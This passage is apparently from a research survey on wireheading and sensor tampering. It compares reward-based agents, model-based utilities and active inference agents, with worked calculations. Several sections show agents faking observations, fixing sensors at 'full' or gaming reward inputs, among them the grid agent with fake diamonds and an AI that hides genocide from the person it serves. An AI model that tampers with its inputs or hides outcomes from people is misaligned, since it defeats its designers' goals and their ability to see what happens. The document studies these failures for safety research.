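Here $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs, and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that the program produces the observations in $h$, given the actions. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Hibbard's agent keeps only the best program, whereas AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. If the candidates are finite models such as POMDPs, a computer can at least approximate the choice of the best one.

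The agent then computes the utility of its history from the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P\big(z\mid h,\lambda(h)\big)\; u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z)$$

Each $z$ is a sequence of internal states that the model could have gone through while producing the agent's observations. The designer's utility function, $u_{\lambda(h)}$, gives each sequence a value, and the agent averages these values, weighted by each sequence's probability. It then plans with the same equations as Ring and Orseau's agents.

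In the foraging example, suppose being fed is worth 1 and being hungry is worth 0. If the agent forages and reads "full", it is fed with probability 0.72/0.74, so its utility is about 0.97. If it tampers and reads "full", its utility is 0.1. The utilities differ despite the identical reading because the agent's history also includes the action that produced the reading. Averaged over the possible readings, the utility is 0.8 for foraging and 0.1 for tampering.

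Hibbard defines utility over actions as well as observations because an agent whose utility ignored its actions could not take into account that it had blinded itself. Hibbard's agent can still control its observations, but it gains nothing by faking them.

### A worked example with a delusion box

In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a hidden variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then a coin toss sets it again. The agent has a single true-or-false observation and three switches:

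- Switch *a* is the agent's guess. The agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if its guess from the previous step matches the hidden variable, and 0 otherwise.
- Switch *b* turns the delusion box on. When it is off, the agent observes the hidden variable.
- Switch *c* sets what the agent observes while the box is on.

The agent first spends a long training period learning how the environment works, then switches to the utility function above. During training it can discover that the hidden variable and its observation are separate. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, the observation returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value.

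With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it never sees the hidden variable and guesses correctly only half the time, so it has a reason to keep the box off.

The result depends on what the designer compares the guess with. If utility came from matching the observation, the agent could set *c* to its own guess and be right every time:

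| Utility for matching | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The hidden variable | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard concludes that the agent will not deceive itself, but the example supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The agent needs to look only once every four steps, just after the coin toss, because it can predict the next three values from that one. It could leave the box on for the other three steps and still average 0.875. A model-based utility function removes the reward for using the box, but gives the agent a reason to avoid it only when there is something useful to see.

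Hibbard acknowledges an extreme case of this, a deterministic world in which an agent that has learned an accurate model doesn't need to observe anything further. He replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. His other example is closer to a random universe, because a hidden variable has a 1 per cent chance of changing unexpectedly at each step, so even one step in the box makes the agent's estimates less accurate.

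Both examples also favour honest observation because the agent earns utility by guessing correctly, which isn't true of most goals. An agent that wants to be fed gains from an accurate hunger reading only if the reading changes what it does next. If it would look for food whatever the reading, it would neither gain nor lose by fixing its sensor at "full".

Hibbard presents his argument as a demonstration by example and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

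### Specifying a goal in a model that doesn't exist yet

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can't refer to particular parts of that model. Hibbard's solution is for the designer to write a description that the agent later matches to something in its model. In the example above, the description was "the environment variable that is observed", which matched the hidden variable. A more realistic goal would be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". To use it, the agent would have to find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health.

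The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard says the agent then fails, or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. If designers know nothing about the environment, they can't write such a description. Hibbard thinks the approach should still work for agents in the physical world, because designers know a good deal about what it contains.

An agent can also make a wrong match. Hibbard imagines one that models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. He argues that an inaccurate model causes failures much simpler than wireheading, so an agent needs an accurate model anyway.

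A designer can avoid the matching problem by defining the world in advance. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, does this in a small simulated world where an agent can do its own task or bring water to thirsty people. Balogh defines harm by what happens to the person, not by what anyone reports. Giving clean water to someone who asked for it scores 1, missing the deadline for a request scores 0.2, and giving anyone poisoned water scores 0. A witness, which may be a sensor, makes the person's state observable but does not determine what counts as harm. There is nothing to match because the world is finite and Balogh specified its states. The agent still depends on the witness for information, and Balogh includes trials with falsified witness reports to find out when the construction fails.

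An agent might also get around a model-based utility function by replacing it with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that his agent would not do this, provided that the environment can't read or alter its program and that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any change by its current utility function, and a future in which it pursues something else is usually worse by that function and never better. Hibbard says that he similarly avoids becoming a drug addict because he would stop caring about his health and his family, and he cares about them now.

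### The reward agent and the utility agent

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the two kinds of agent side by side. Each takes one action, $a$. $B(s\mid a)$ is the agent's probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is its probability of receiving reward $r$ in that state. The reward agent values an action by its expected reward, and the utility agent by the expected utility of the resulting state:

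$$V^{\text{RL}}(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_u(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

In their example, an agent plays chess and gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent reward agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can alter its sensors to report the maximum reward. A utility agent that assigns 1 to winning positions and −1 to losing ones tries to win at either level of intelligence.

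Suppose the agent wins 70 per cent of the games it plays and loses the rest. If it spends a game altering its sensor, it runs out of time and loses.

| | Play the game | Alter the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | 0.4 | 1 |
| Utility agent | 0.4 | −1 |

Both agents use the same $B(s\mid a)$, so both predict that altering the sensor loses the game, but only the utility agent's score depends on the game's outcome.

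Everitt and Hutter relate this difference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the most pleasant delusions imaginable while making them useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not.

A utility agent is harder to direct than a reward agent, which anyone can control by giving it rewards. Someone has to write the utility function by hand, which is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy. The function also has to apply to the agent's internal representation of states, which the designers may not be able to interpret if it is a neural network. Everitt and Hutter's main proposal is for the agent to learn its utility function from rewards, but this creates a new opportunity for tampering, because the agent can alter the evidence it learns from.

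### A utility over states can still endorse delusion

The utility agent is safe only if its utility function ignores the state of its sensors. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter split the state into two parts: the inner state $x$, which includes the chess board, and the delusion function $d$, which describes what the sensors do to the reward before the agent receives it. If the utility depends only on the inner state, then

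$$V_u(a)=\sum_{x}u(x)\sum_{d}B(x,d\mid a)=\sum_{x}u(x)\,B(x\mid a)$$

No value depends on the delusion, so it drops out of the sum. The agent therefore has no incentive to deceive itself, and it values an action that alters the sensor only for its effect on the rest of the world.

Everitt and Hutter then construct a utility function over states that has the opposite effect:

$$u(s)=d\big(u'(x)\big)$$

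Here $u'$ gives the true value of the position, and $d$ turns it into the reward that the sensor reports. The reported reward is formally a function of the state, since the sensor's condition is part of the state. But if the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, every position is worth 1, so the agent behaves like a reward agent. Ueltzhöffer's simulated car has a milder form of this problem, because its preference is over a hidden state that copies a sensor reading.

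The result also holds approximately. Suppose that altering the sensor can change the utility of any state by at most 0.05. The agent will then tamper only if doing so lowers its expected utility from the board by less than 0.05. In the chess example, tampering lowers it by 1.4, so the agent plays. If tampering did not lower it at all, the agent might still tamper.

According to the footnotes, Hibbard, in private communication, considers his model-based utility functions different in spirit from utilities over inner states, while Everitt and Hutter think that a similar argument applies to both. However, Hibbard's agent learns what its sensor does and values its history accordingly, while Everitt and Hutter assume that someone can separate the sensor from the rest of the state.

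### Tampering with the input to a reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes changing a reward function from input tampering, which means giving the function false information. Using a delusion box is one example. Another is a self-driving car that stops driving after it discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

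The paper counts a change in what a sensor shows as tampering only if it takes the relation between the world and the observation outside the range that the designers intended, as when a robot tapes a picture over its camera lens. The camera also shows something different whenever the robot turns its head, but the designers expect that.

The paper analyses the problem with a causal influence diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. Two paths lead from the agent's first action, $A_1$, to its next reward, $R_2$:

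$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

On the first path, the action changes the state of the world, $S_2$, which changes the observation and then the reward. On the second, the action changes $\Theta^O_2$, the function that turns states into observations. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path from one of its actions to a reward. The world and the observation function both lie on such paths, so the agent may want to tamper with the observation function. The diagram can't show that it will, because a path means only that an influence is possible.

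If the reward depended directly on the state, the observation function could affect the reward only by changing what the agent sees and therefore what it does next. The paper shows that when every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. An agent rewarded for the state of the world would therefore have a reason to clean its lens, but not to tape a picture over it.

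The paper illustrates input tampering with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. Two special squares lie elsewhere in the grid. Each time the agent steps on one, a fake diamond appears in its view, and each time it steps on the other, a fake rock appears. The fakes stay in its view wherever it goes, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

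If an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent has some reason not to fake them, because it needs them to decide what to do. For example, an agent that covers its view with four fake diamonds can't see where it is going. This restraint weakens if the agent can learn the route first and cover its view afterwards, and it disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

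### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function can also remove the incentive to tamper, at least in principle, without referring to hidden states. It can instead depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, the designer can reward the agent only for as long as it acts that way. In the grid, the agent would be rewarded only if it took one step up, then one step right, and then stopped. Fetching a fake diamond would forfeit the reward, whatever the agent saw afterwards.

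*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes this solution as perhaps impractical, since a designer who knew the right sequence of actions could program it directly. A useful reward function would detect when the task is complete and leave the agent to work out how to complete it, which is difficult if the agent can influence the function's input.

In the LessWrong post *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, Alex Mennen argues that rewarding the task as usual and penalising actions that look like tampering would require a perfect penalty rule, because the agent would exploit any flaw. He prefers to assign utility to the program that the world is running on, together with the agent's actions. This resembles Hibbard's proposal, except that the agent averages over all the programs that fit its history instead of choosing the most probable one.

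*save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, a reply on the same forum, proves that utilities over histories and utilities over programs can express the same preferences. Given a utility over programs, one can assign each history the average utility of the programs that fit it, weighted by their probability, and the agent will choose the same actions. Hibbard's $u(h)$ is also a function of the history. Any agent that values the modelled world could therefore be given a history-based utility instead, but valuing the modelled world lets the designer describe a good outcome rather than list every history in which the agent has cheated.

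The post's title comes from an example of how such a list can go wrong. The designers give a high value to histories that seem to them to describe the rescue of a princess, but the agent finds it much easier to produce such a history by playing Super Mario than by becoming a hero.

One commenter on Mennen's post objected that his version only restates the problem, because the designer still has to specify which worlds contain a delusion box. Mennen replied that the agent already considers both a world where something good happens and a world that merely looks the same to it. He is right about the agent's beliefs, but the designer still has to specify what in each program counts as a rescued princess, which is the matching problem Hibbard described.

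The 2021 paper describes a version of Hibbard's idea in which the reward function takes the agent's belief about the hidden state as its input. This belief summarises the history, so it adds no information, but it is shorter and includes everything the agent uses to plan. The method works in the grid because the agent's view is accurate at first and it can clear the fakes later, so tracking the real diamonds helps it predict what it will see.

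Valuing the modelled world works less well when no observation reveals what the designer cares about. As a commenter on the princess post pointed out, an agent selects its models for how well they predict its sensory inputs, not for how well they represent what is valuable. If a stomach full of water always felt the same as a stomach full of food and had the same observable consequences, the agent would have no reason to distinguish them in its model, and a utility function that valued food would have nothing in the model to apply to.

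## Do preferences over states work inside expected free energy?

An active inference agent that prefers being fed to being hungry will not usually tamper with its senses instead of eating. It may still tamper with them while it eats, because a sensor that always gives the same reading has zero ambiguity, and ambiguity is one of the two terms in the expected free energy that the agent minimizes. The figures for the foraging agent below are calculated from the formulas with made-up probabilities, not simulated.

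### The agent goes back to foraging

The preference of 0.95 to 0.05 now applies to being fed or hungry rather than to the readings "full" and "empty". Foraging still leaves the agent fed with probability 0.8, and tampering leaves it fed with probability 0.1. The agent still knows when its sensor has been altered, and it has no preference about the sensor's state.

The risk over states is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.140 for foraging and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) = 2.376 for tampering.

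| | Forage | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states | 0.140 | 2.376 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.465 | 2.376 |

An agent that picks policies with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$ now forages about 87 per cent of the time, and one that picks the policy with the lower $G$ always forages.

Strengthening a preference over states also discourages tampering instead of encouraging it. When the preference was over readings, the agent tampered once its preference for "full" exceeded 0.72. With a preference over states, it tampers only if its preference for being fed is below about 0.55. A stronger preference increases the penalty for hunger, which is much more likely after tampering.

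### Foraging with a stuck sensor

Suppose the agent has a third policy, fixing its sensor at "full" and foraging in the same step. It is fed as often as before, so its risk is still 0.140. The ambiguity is zero because the reading never varies. The total of 0.140 beats the 0.465 for foraging with a working sensor.

The agent has no preferences over sensor readings, so a sensor stuck on "empty" also scores 0.140. The agent gains from altering the sensor only because the readings become predictable, not because they make it look well fed. It would alter the sensor even if doing so took time away from foraging, as long as its chance of being fed stayed above about 64 per cent.

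Sharpening the preference doesn't remove this incentive. Both ways of foraging have the same risk whatever the preference, so the stuck sensor always scores better by 0.325.

The advantage also grows with the number of sensors, because the ambiguities of sensors that err independently add up. With seven such sensors, each right 90 per cent of the time, the agent could be almost certain whether it was fed, but their total ambiguity would be 2.276. Foraging with all seven working would score 2.415. Disabling all seven without foraging would score lower, at 2.376, so the agent would prefer to do that.

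### Unambiguous readings can be uninformative

In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa and colleagues explain that minimising ambiguity means choosing states that produce "unambiguous and informative outcomes". Friston and colleagues use the same words in *Sophisticated Inference*. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, by Da Costa and colleagues, compares this to looking for lost keys at night first under the streetlight, where you can tell whether they are there.

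Someone who closes their eyes also gets an unambiguous view. Four sensors, each used while foraging, show the difference:

| Sensor | Ambiguity | Information gain | Risk over states plus ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0.500 | 0.140 |
| Right 90 per cent of the time | 0.325 | 0.248 | 0.465 |
| Random, like a coin toss | 0.693 | 0 | 0.833 |
| Stuck on "full" | 0 | 0 | 0.140 |

The perfect sensor and the stuck sensor get the same score, even though the first gives the agent all the available information and the second gives it none.

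Information gain equals the entropy of the readings minus ambiguity. Reducing ambiguity increases information gain if the entropy stays the same, but fixing a sensor at one reading reduces both entropy and ambiguity to zero, so the agent learns nothing from it. $G_o$ includes the entropy term and $G_s$ doesn't, so a reduction in ambiguity counts in full in $G_s$ even when the agent learns less. "Unambiguous and informative" therefore describes the observation form better, but Da Costa's and Friston's papers both apply it to the state form.

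The description is accurate when only the amount of noise changes. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) studies an agent whose sensor is noisier in some places than others. In a small example, the noise variance is 1 if the agent stays and 5 if it moves. Staying yields about 0.55 nats of information and moving yields about 0.17. The less ambiguous place is also more informative because the sensor responds equally strongly to the state in both places.

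A stuck sensor doesn't respond to the state at all. With continuous readings like those in Corva's model, a stuck sensor can lower ambiguity without limit, because the entropy of a continuous signal falls without bound as its noise shrinks. If the foraging agent had a continuous hunger reading, fixing it at a constant value with a tenth of the original noise would lower ambiguity by 2.303 nats, which is more than the 2.236 nats of extra risk from not foraging.

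Nuijten and colleagues describe the effect of minimising expected free energy more cautiously, as a preference for states with "well-predicted observations". States in which a sensor is stuck fit that description, because the sensor's readings are easy to predict.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), by contrast, treats the two forms as equal. Its derivation starts from risk over states plus ambiguity and ends with information gain plus expected log preference over observations. On the way, it replaces the preferred probability of a state with an expression built from the agent's own belief after an observation. A stuck reading leaves that belief unchanged, so the substitution would make the foraging agent prefer to be fed 80 per cent of the time, only because it expects to be. The two forms aren't equal if the preference is held at 0.95.

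### Replacing ambiguity with information gain

A modeller can keep the preference over states and score the agent's curiosity directly:

$$G'(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P^*(s)\big] - \text{information gain}$$

Foraging has an average penalty of 0.640 for its predicted states. With a working sensor, an information gain of 0.248 lowers the score to 0.392. A stuck sensor provides no information gain, so the score stays at 0.640. This reverses the ranking, and tampering without foraging still scores much worse, at 2.701.

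The new score equals risk over states plus the average uncertainty about the state that remains after the agent reads its sensor. The second term replaces ambiguity, which measures how unsure the agent would be of the reading if it knew the state. For the four sensors in the table, the remaining uncertainty is 0, 0.252, 0.500 and 0.500, so the stuck sensor is now as bad as the random one.

This protection depends on the agent having something to learn. If foraging always succeeded, both sensors would score 0.051, and the agent would have no reason to keep the working one.

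The change is also harder to justify theoretically, because Da Costa's derivation of the state form doesn't lead to this score. The derivation does allow a modeller to drop ambiguity and keep only risk, which removes the incentive to alter the sensor. But both sensors then score 0.140, so the agent has no incentive to protect the sensor either. The formalism does leave some room for choice. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) begins with a joint preference over states and observations, and notes that the curiosity term becomes information gain under one interpretation.

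Another remedy is to give the agent a preference about its sensor state. If each policy determines that state with certainty, a preference of more than about 0.58 for a working sensor offsets the 0.325 advantage of a stuck one. With seven sensors, the whole set would need a preference of about 0.91. This remedy again requires specifying in advance everything that counts as tampering.

### Does a longer horizon help?

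Adding up scores over more steps makes the problem worse. Over ten steps, foraging scores 4.65 with a working sensor and 1.40 with a stuck one. The risk of starvation doesn't discourage the agent from using the stuck sensor, because it eats just as often with either one.

A planner like the one in *Sophisticated Inference* considers how future readings will change its actions, which can give it a different reason to value a working sensor. In the basic example this makes no difference, since the agent should forage whatever it reads. However far ahead the agent plans, taking a reading is also worthwhile on at most 43 per cent of steps, because each reading adds 0.325 to the score, a forager with a stuck sensor scores 0.140 per step, and risk can't fall below zero.

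The reading matters more if it tells the agent where the food is. Suppose there are two patches and only one of them ever has food. The agent doesn't know which, and a visit to the right patch always leaves it fed. With one step to go, it chooses a patch at random, and a stuck sensor is better by 0.325. With two steps, the first reading can tell it whether to switch patches:

| Two-step plan | Risk over states | Ambiguity | Total |
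|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck for both steps | 1.661 | 0 | 1.661 |
| Sensor works for the first step only | 0.851 | 0.325 | 1.176 |
| Sensor works for both steps | 0.851 | 0.650 | 1.501 |

A horizon of two steps is enough to make the agent look once, but it then has a reason to hold its sensor reading fixed. After the first reading, it picks the right patch 90 per cent of the time, and its risk is only 0.021 per step. Looking again adds 0.325 to expected free energy, so it can't lower the total with fewer than 16 steps left. Hibbard's agent also needed to look only occasionally, but it gained nothing by using the delusion box in between, whereas this agent avoids that 0.325 every time it doesn't look.

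### Goals on hidden states in published models

Several published models already place goals on hidden states, though none of those described here was built to prevent tampering. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) does so to make planning more efficient. Its method, inductive planning, gives the agent one or more intended states and works backwards from them. The program marks every state from which an intended state is reachable in one step, then every state from which those are reachable in one step, and so on until it reaches the agent's current state. This identifies the states the agent must avoid at the next step to stay on the shortest path. The program adds a large penalty, $H$, to policies likely to lead to those states, and the agent chooses policies with probability proportional to $\exp(-G-H)$.

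They tested this in a simulated version of the game Pong, modelled on an experiment with neurons grown in a dish. Whenever the agent missed the ball, all its sensory channels received random input. Without intended states, the agent learned to avoid misses and managed rallies of up to seven hits, but at most four on a wider, shallower court. When the researchers made hitting the ball an intended state, the agent played fluently on the harder court after about three minutes of simulated time.

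The Tower of Hanoi gave a clearer comparison. Two agents, each looking only one step ahead, had to rearrange four balls on three towers into a target pattern. The agent with preferences only over what it saw failed on problems that needed five or more moves. The agent with the target as an intended state solved all 100 problems, some of which took eight moves or more.

The intended states don't replace preferences over observations. In this method, $G$ still contains risk over outcomes, and $H$ is added to it. For the foraging agent, that leaves part of the original problem in place. Suppose the agent is hungry, its intended state is being fed, and each policy pays a cost of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, multiplied by its probability of leaving the agent hungry:

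| Policy | Score with a 0.95 preference for reading "full" | Score with no preference between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Forage, working sensor | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| Forage, stuck sensor | 1.43 | 2.07 |
| Tamper without foraging | 6.27 | 6.91 |

In both cases the intended state makes the agent forage. If the agent also prefers to read "full", it makes its sensor stick on "full" while it forages. If it has no preference between readings, $G$ differs between policies only in information gain, and the agent keeps the sensor working. So in this example, an intended state with no preference between readings avoids both problems. Friston and his colleagues didn't test this, but they say that inductive planning requires precise beliefs about hidden states, which an agent with a stuck sensor would lack.

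Some newer models combine the two kinds of preference in other ways. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) allows preferences over states and observations in the same planning problem. If a 0.95 preference for reading "full" were added to the foraging agent's state score, foraging would score 1.28 with a working sensor and 0.19 with a stuck one. The added preference more than triples the advantage of tampering, even though it may seem only to reinforce the first.

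### Learning which states are goals

The agent in Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, starts without a model and works out its own goal states. It plays a small arcade game in which it bounces a ball off a paddle to hit targets. Its input is 108 pixels plus three channels for rewards, punishments and the paddle's position. The agent first plays at random to learn how its observations fit together. It then keeps the states that lead to or from a goal state and discards those that lead to punishment. After about 170 games, it plays without losses and earns the maximum of 11 rewards in each game.

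A goal state here is a hidden state that generates rewarded observations. The agent plans over hidden states, but the reward channel determines which of them it treats as goals. Nothing in the game lets the agent alter that channel. If something did, and the agent came across it during random play, the resulting state would count as a goal state, and the learning procedure would keep the paths to it.

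An optional last step could make the mistake harder to detect. The procedure merges states that predict the same rewards, punishments and paddle positions, now and later, even if they look different on the screen. This cut the number of states by about 30 per cent, and the agent still played without losses. But a state with a real hit and a state with a faked reward would also merge if they predicted the same values in those three channels. The model would then have one state for both, so no preference over its states could favour the real hit.

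### Planning with beliefs

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compares an active inference agent, which prefers not to run out of energy and plans over a long horizon, with agents built on two other theories of motivation. The active inference agent lives on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and it has to infer whether each one currently holds food. It settles at one food source and stays close to it.

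The paper attributes this partly to ambiguity. At a food source, the agent sees for certain whether there is food, and elsewhere its signal about that source is a coin toss. Low ambiguity and high information therefore go together, as they do in Corva's model. If the distant signal were always "no food", ambiguity would be zero everywhere and would give the agent no reason to go and look. The agent also observes its energy level perfectly, and none of its actions can make that reading inaccurate, so the model doesn't test its preference over energy.

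Torresan and colleagues say that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences and what effect the choice has. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, however, Da Costa and colleagues recommend active inference for making safe decisions, because the user can write the agent's goals into its model explicitly and because minimising risk makes the agent avoid outcomes it disfavours. Both reasons apply to the foraging agent. Its only explicit goal is to be fed, and it avoids hunger, but the ambiguity term still gives it a reason to disable its sensor.

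## What must the agent's model contain for this to work?

A preference for being fed helps an agent only if the agent can use its model to infer when it is fed. In the foraging example, the modeller supplied such a model, with separate states for the stomach and the sensor and correct probabilities for the effects of tampering. An agent that learns its model from experience may lack some of these, and its preference over states can then fail as badly as a preference over sensor readings.

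### Knowing that the sensor can fail

A foraging agent without a sensor state in its model can wrongly learn that tampering feeds it, whether its preferences are over readings or over states. Suppose the agent prefers to be fed with probability 0.95, its model has only the states "fed" and "hungry", and it treats every reading as 90 per cent reliable. It starts with no idea what tampering does and must learn this by counting.

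Active inference agents usually learn probabilities by adding each inferred outcome to a running tally. Suppose the tally for tampering starts at one "fed" and one "hungry". The agent tampers and reads "full". Because it trusts the sensor, it concludes that it is fed with probability 0.9, so it adds 0.9 to "fed" and 0.1 to "hungry". Every later attempt also reads "full", and after five attempts the agent believes that tampering feeds it 82 per cent of the time. Foraging feeds it 80 per cent of the time, so tampering now looks better. With more attempts the estimate approaches 1:

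| | Forage | Tamper |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being fed | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Believed probability of being fed | 0.8 | 1 |
| Risk over states | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Expected free energy | 0.465 | 0.376 |

A stronger preference makes the mistake worse. Raising it to 0.99 increases the advantage of tampering from 0.089 to 0.419. But a stronger preference made the agent with a sensor state less likely to tamper.

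*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa et al.) describes a similar failure in agents whose inference is too approximate, which misjudge the state they are in and add to the wrong tallies. The foraging agent uses exact inference but makes the same mistake because its model has no state for what really happened.

An agent could discover the missing sensor state by checking its sensor after the alteration wears off, as Hibbard's agent could by switching its delusion box off. Suppose the alteration lasts one step, and the agent knows that its stomach doesn't change if it then waits a step. When it tampers and then waits, it reads "full" and then "empty" 82 per cent of the time. Under a model without a sensor state, one of those readings must be an error, so the pair has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whether the agent is fed or hungry. On average, each such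 check multiplies the odds in favour of a model with a sensor state by about 4.7. An agent that starts out 1,000 to 1 against that model would therefore come to favour it after about five checks.

The agent must have such a model among its candidates, and it must run the checks. Learning agents don't always gather the data they need. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion and colleagues trained neural-network agents on a task involving images. Agents that maximised reward solved the task, but an agent that minimised expected free energy kept choosing the action "down". It became good at predicting the results of that action and remained uncertain about the others. The curiosity term in that version of expected free energy caused this behaviour by rewarding the agent for making its predictions agree with its later inferences. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion and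 colleagues point out that calculating information gain entirely from the agent's forecast prevents it.

If the sensor stays stuck on "full", the evidence is much weaker. Even a well-fed agent should read "empty" one time in ten, but it would take 66 consecutive "full" readings to outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a stuck sensor. By then the agent would believe that its sensor was stuck, but it would not know whether it was hungry. A device that showed "empty" at random one time in ten would leave no evidence, because its readings would look like those of a working sensor in an agent that always eats.

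Checking can't help if no possible observation would reveal whether the agent is fed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that, in that case, a model that learns only by predicting observations does not need to represent the difference. Real hunger has other effects, such as weakness, and an agent that can sense them can learn from them.

The paper also suggests making the agent seek revealing evidence by rewarding it only when its history makes clear that it has completed the task. Suppose the foraging agent, with a sensor state in its model, gets a reward only when it is at least 95 per cent sure that it is fed. If it forages with a working sensor and reads "full", its confidence is 0.72/0.74, or 97 per cent, so it earns the reward 74 per cent of the time. With a stuck sensor, its confidence stays at 80 per cent and it never earns the reward. This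 rule would also discourage the agent from disabling its sensor while it eats, something the ambiguity term encourages.

### Finding the right state in a learned model

A modeller who wants to place a preference on "fed" has to find the part of the model that represents being fed. A learned model may instead have separate variables for stomach volume, blood sugar and fat reserves, and a preference on stomach volume would make the agent drink water.

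*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes this difficulty for an AI that tries to help a person. People care about things they infer from their senses, such as trees and other people's happiness. These are latent variables (hidden states) in a person's model of the world. People care about the true values of these variables, not only their estimates. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out. To act on such a wish, the AI needs to know what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to the variable in the person's model.

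Wentworth lists several ways this can fail. The variable may correspond to nothing real, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. The person may never have estimated it, because people can care about strangers they have never thought about. The person's observations may not determine it, since someone who is smiling may be miserable.

One of his examples resembles sensory tampering. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show news reports of mass graves, but notices nothing wrong in worlds where a genocide is happening out of sight. The AI concludes that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. If it acts on this, it improves what the person sees without stopping the killings.

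Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would avoid this, but only if the person could predict what each action would do. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's model of the world. If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but the things the person cares about may not be defined in a better model. Wentworth expects that some variables in the two models can be matched, because a concept like "tree" picks out a recurring pattern that helps anyone who notices it make predictions.

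"Fed" is probably closer to "tree" than to "ghost", since being fed affects strength, survival and later hunger. Something like it would be useful in a sufficiently good model of an animal's body, but the modeller would still need to work out where in the model to look for it.

*Disentangling Shape and Pose for Object-Centric Deep Active Inference Models* (2022) tries to make learned states easier to interpret by using a neural network model of three-dimensional objects that represents shape, pose and category separately. The models that separated them best also performed best when an agent used them to reach its preferred observations. But because the goals were observations, the experiment didn't test whether a person could specify a goal directly in terms of the pose variable.

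Another approach is to learn the goal states. In *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels* (2024), a "preference network" takes the agent's representation of each object in a scene and produces the state that object should be in. It can't start learning until the world model has settled, because nobody knows in advance how the world model will arrange its states. If the world model kept learning afterwards, the preference network's output could come to mean something else.

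### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent that discovers a missing sensor state has to replace its model, and its old preferences may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. The paper's example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, which would leave its goal undefined.

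Preferences over observations avoid the problem, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc still rejects them, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal. His models are like active inference models, with hidden states, a table of transition probabilities for each action and a table of observation probabilities. A program looks for a mapping $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones, and a second mapping back, such that each model can imitate the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence. Each new state $s'$ then takes its value from the old states that it maps to:

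$$U_1(s')=\sum_{s}\phi(s\mid s')\,U_0(s)$$

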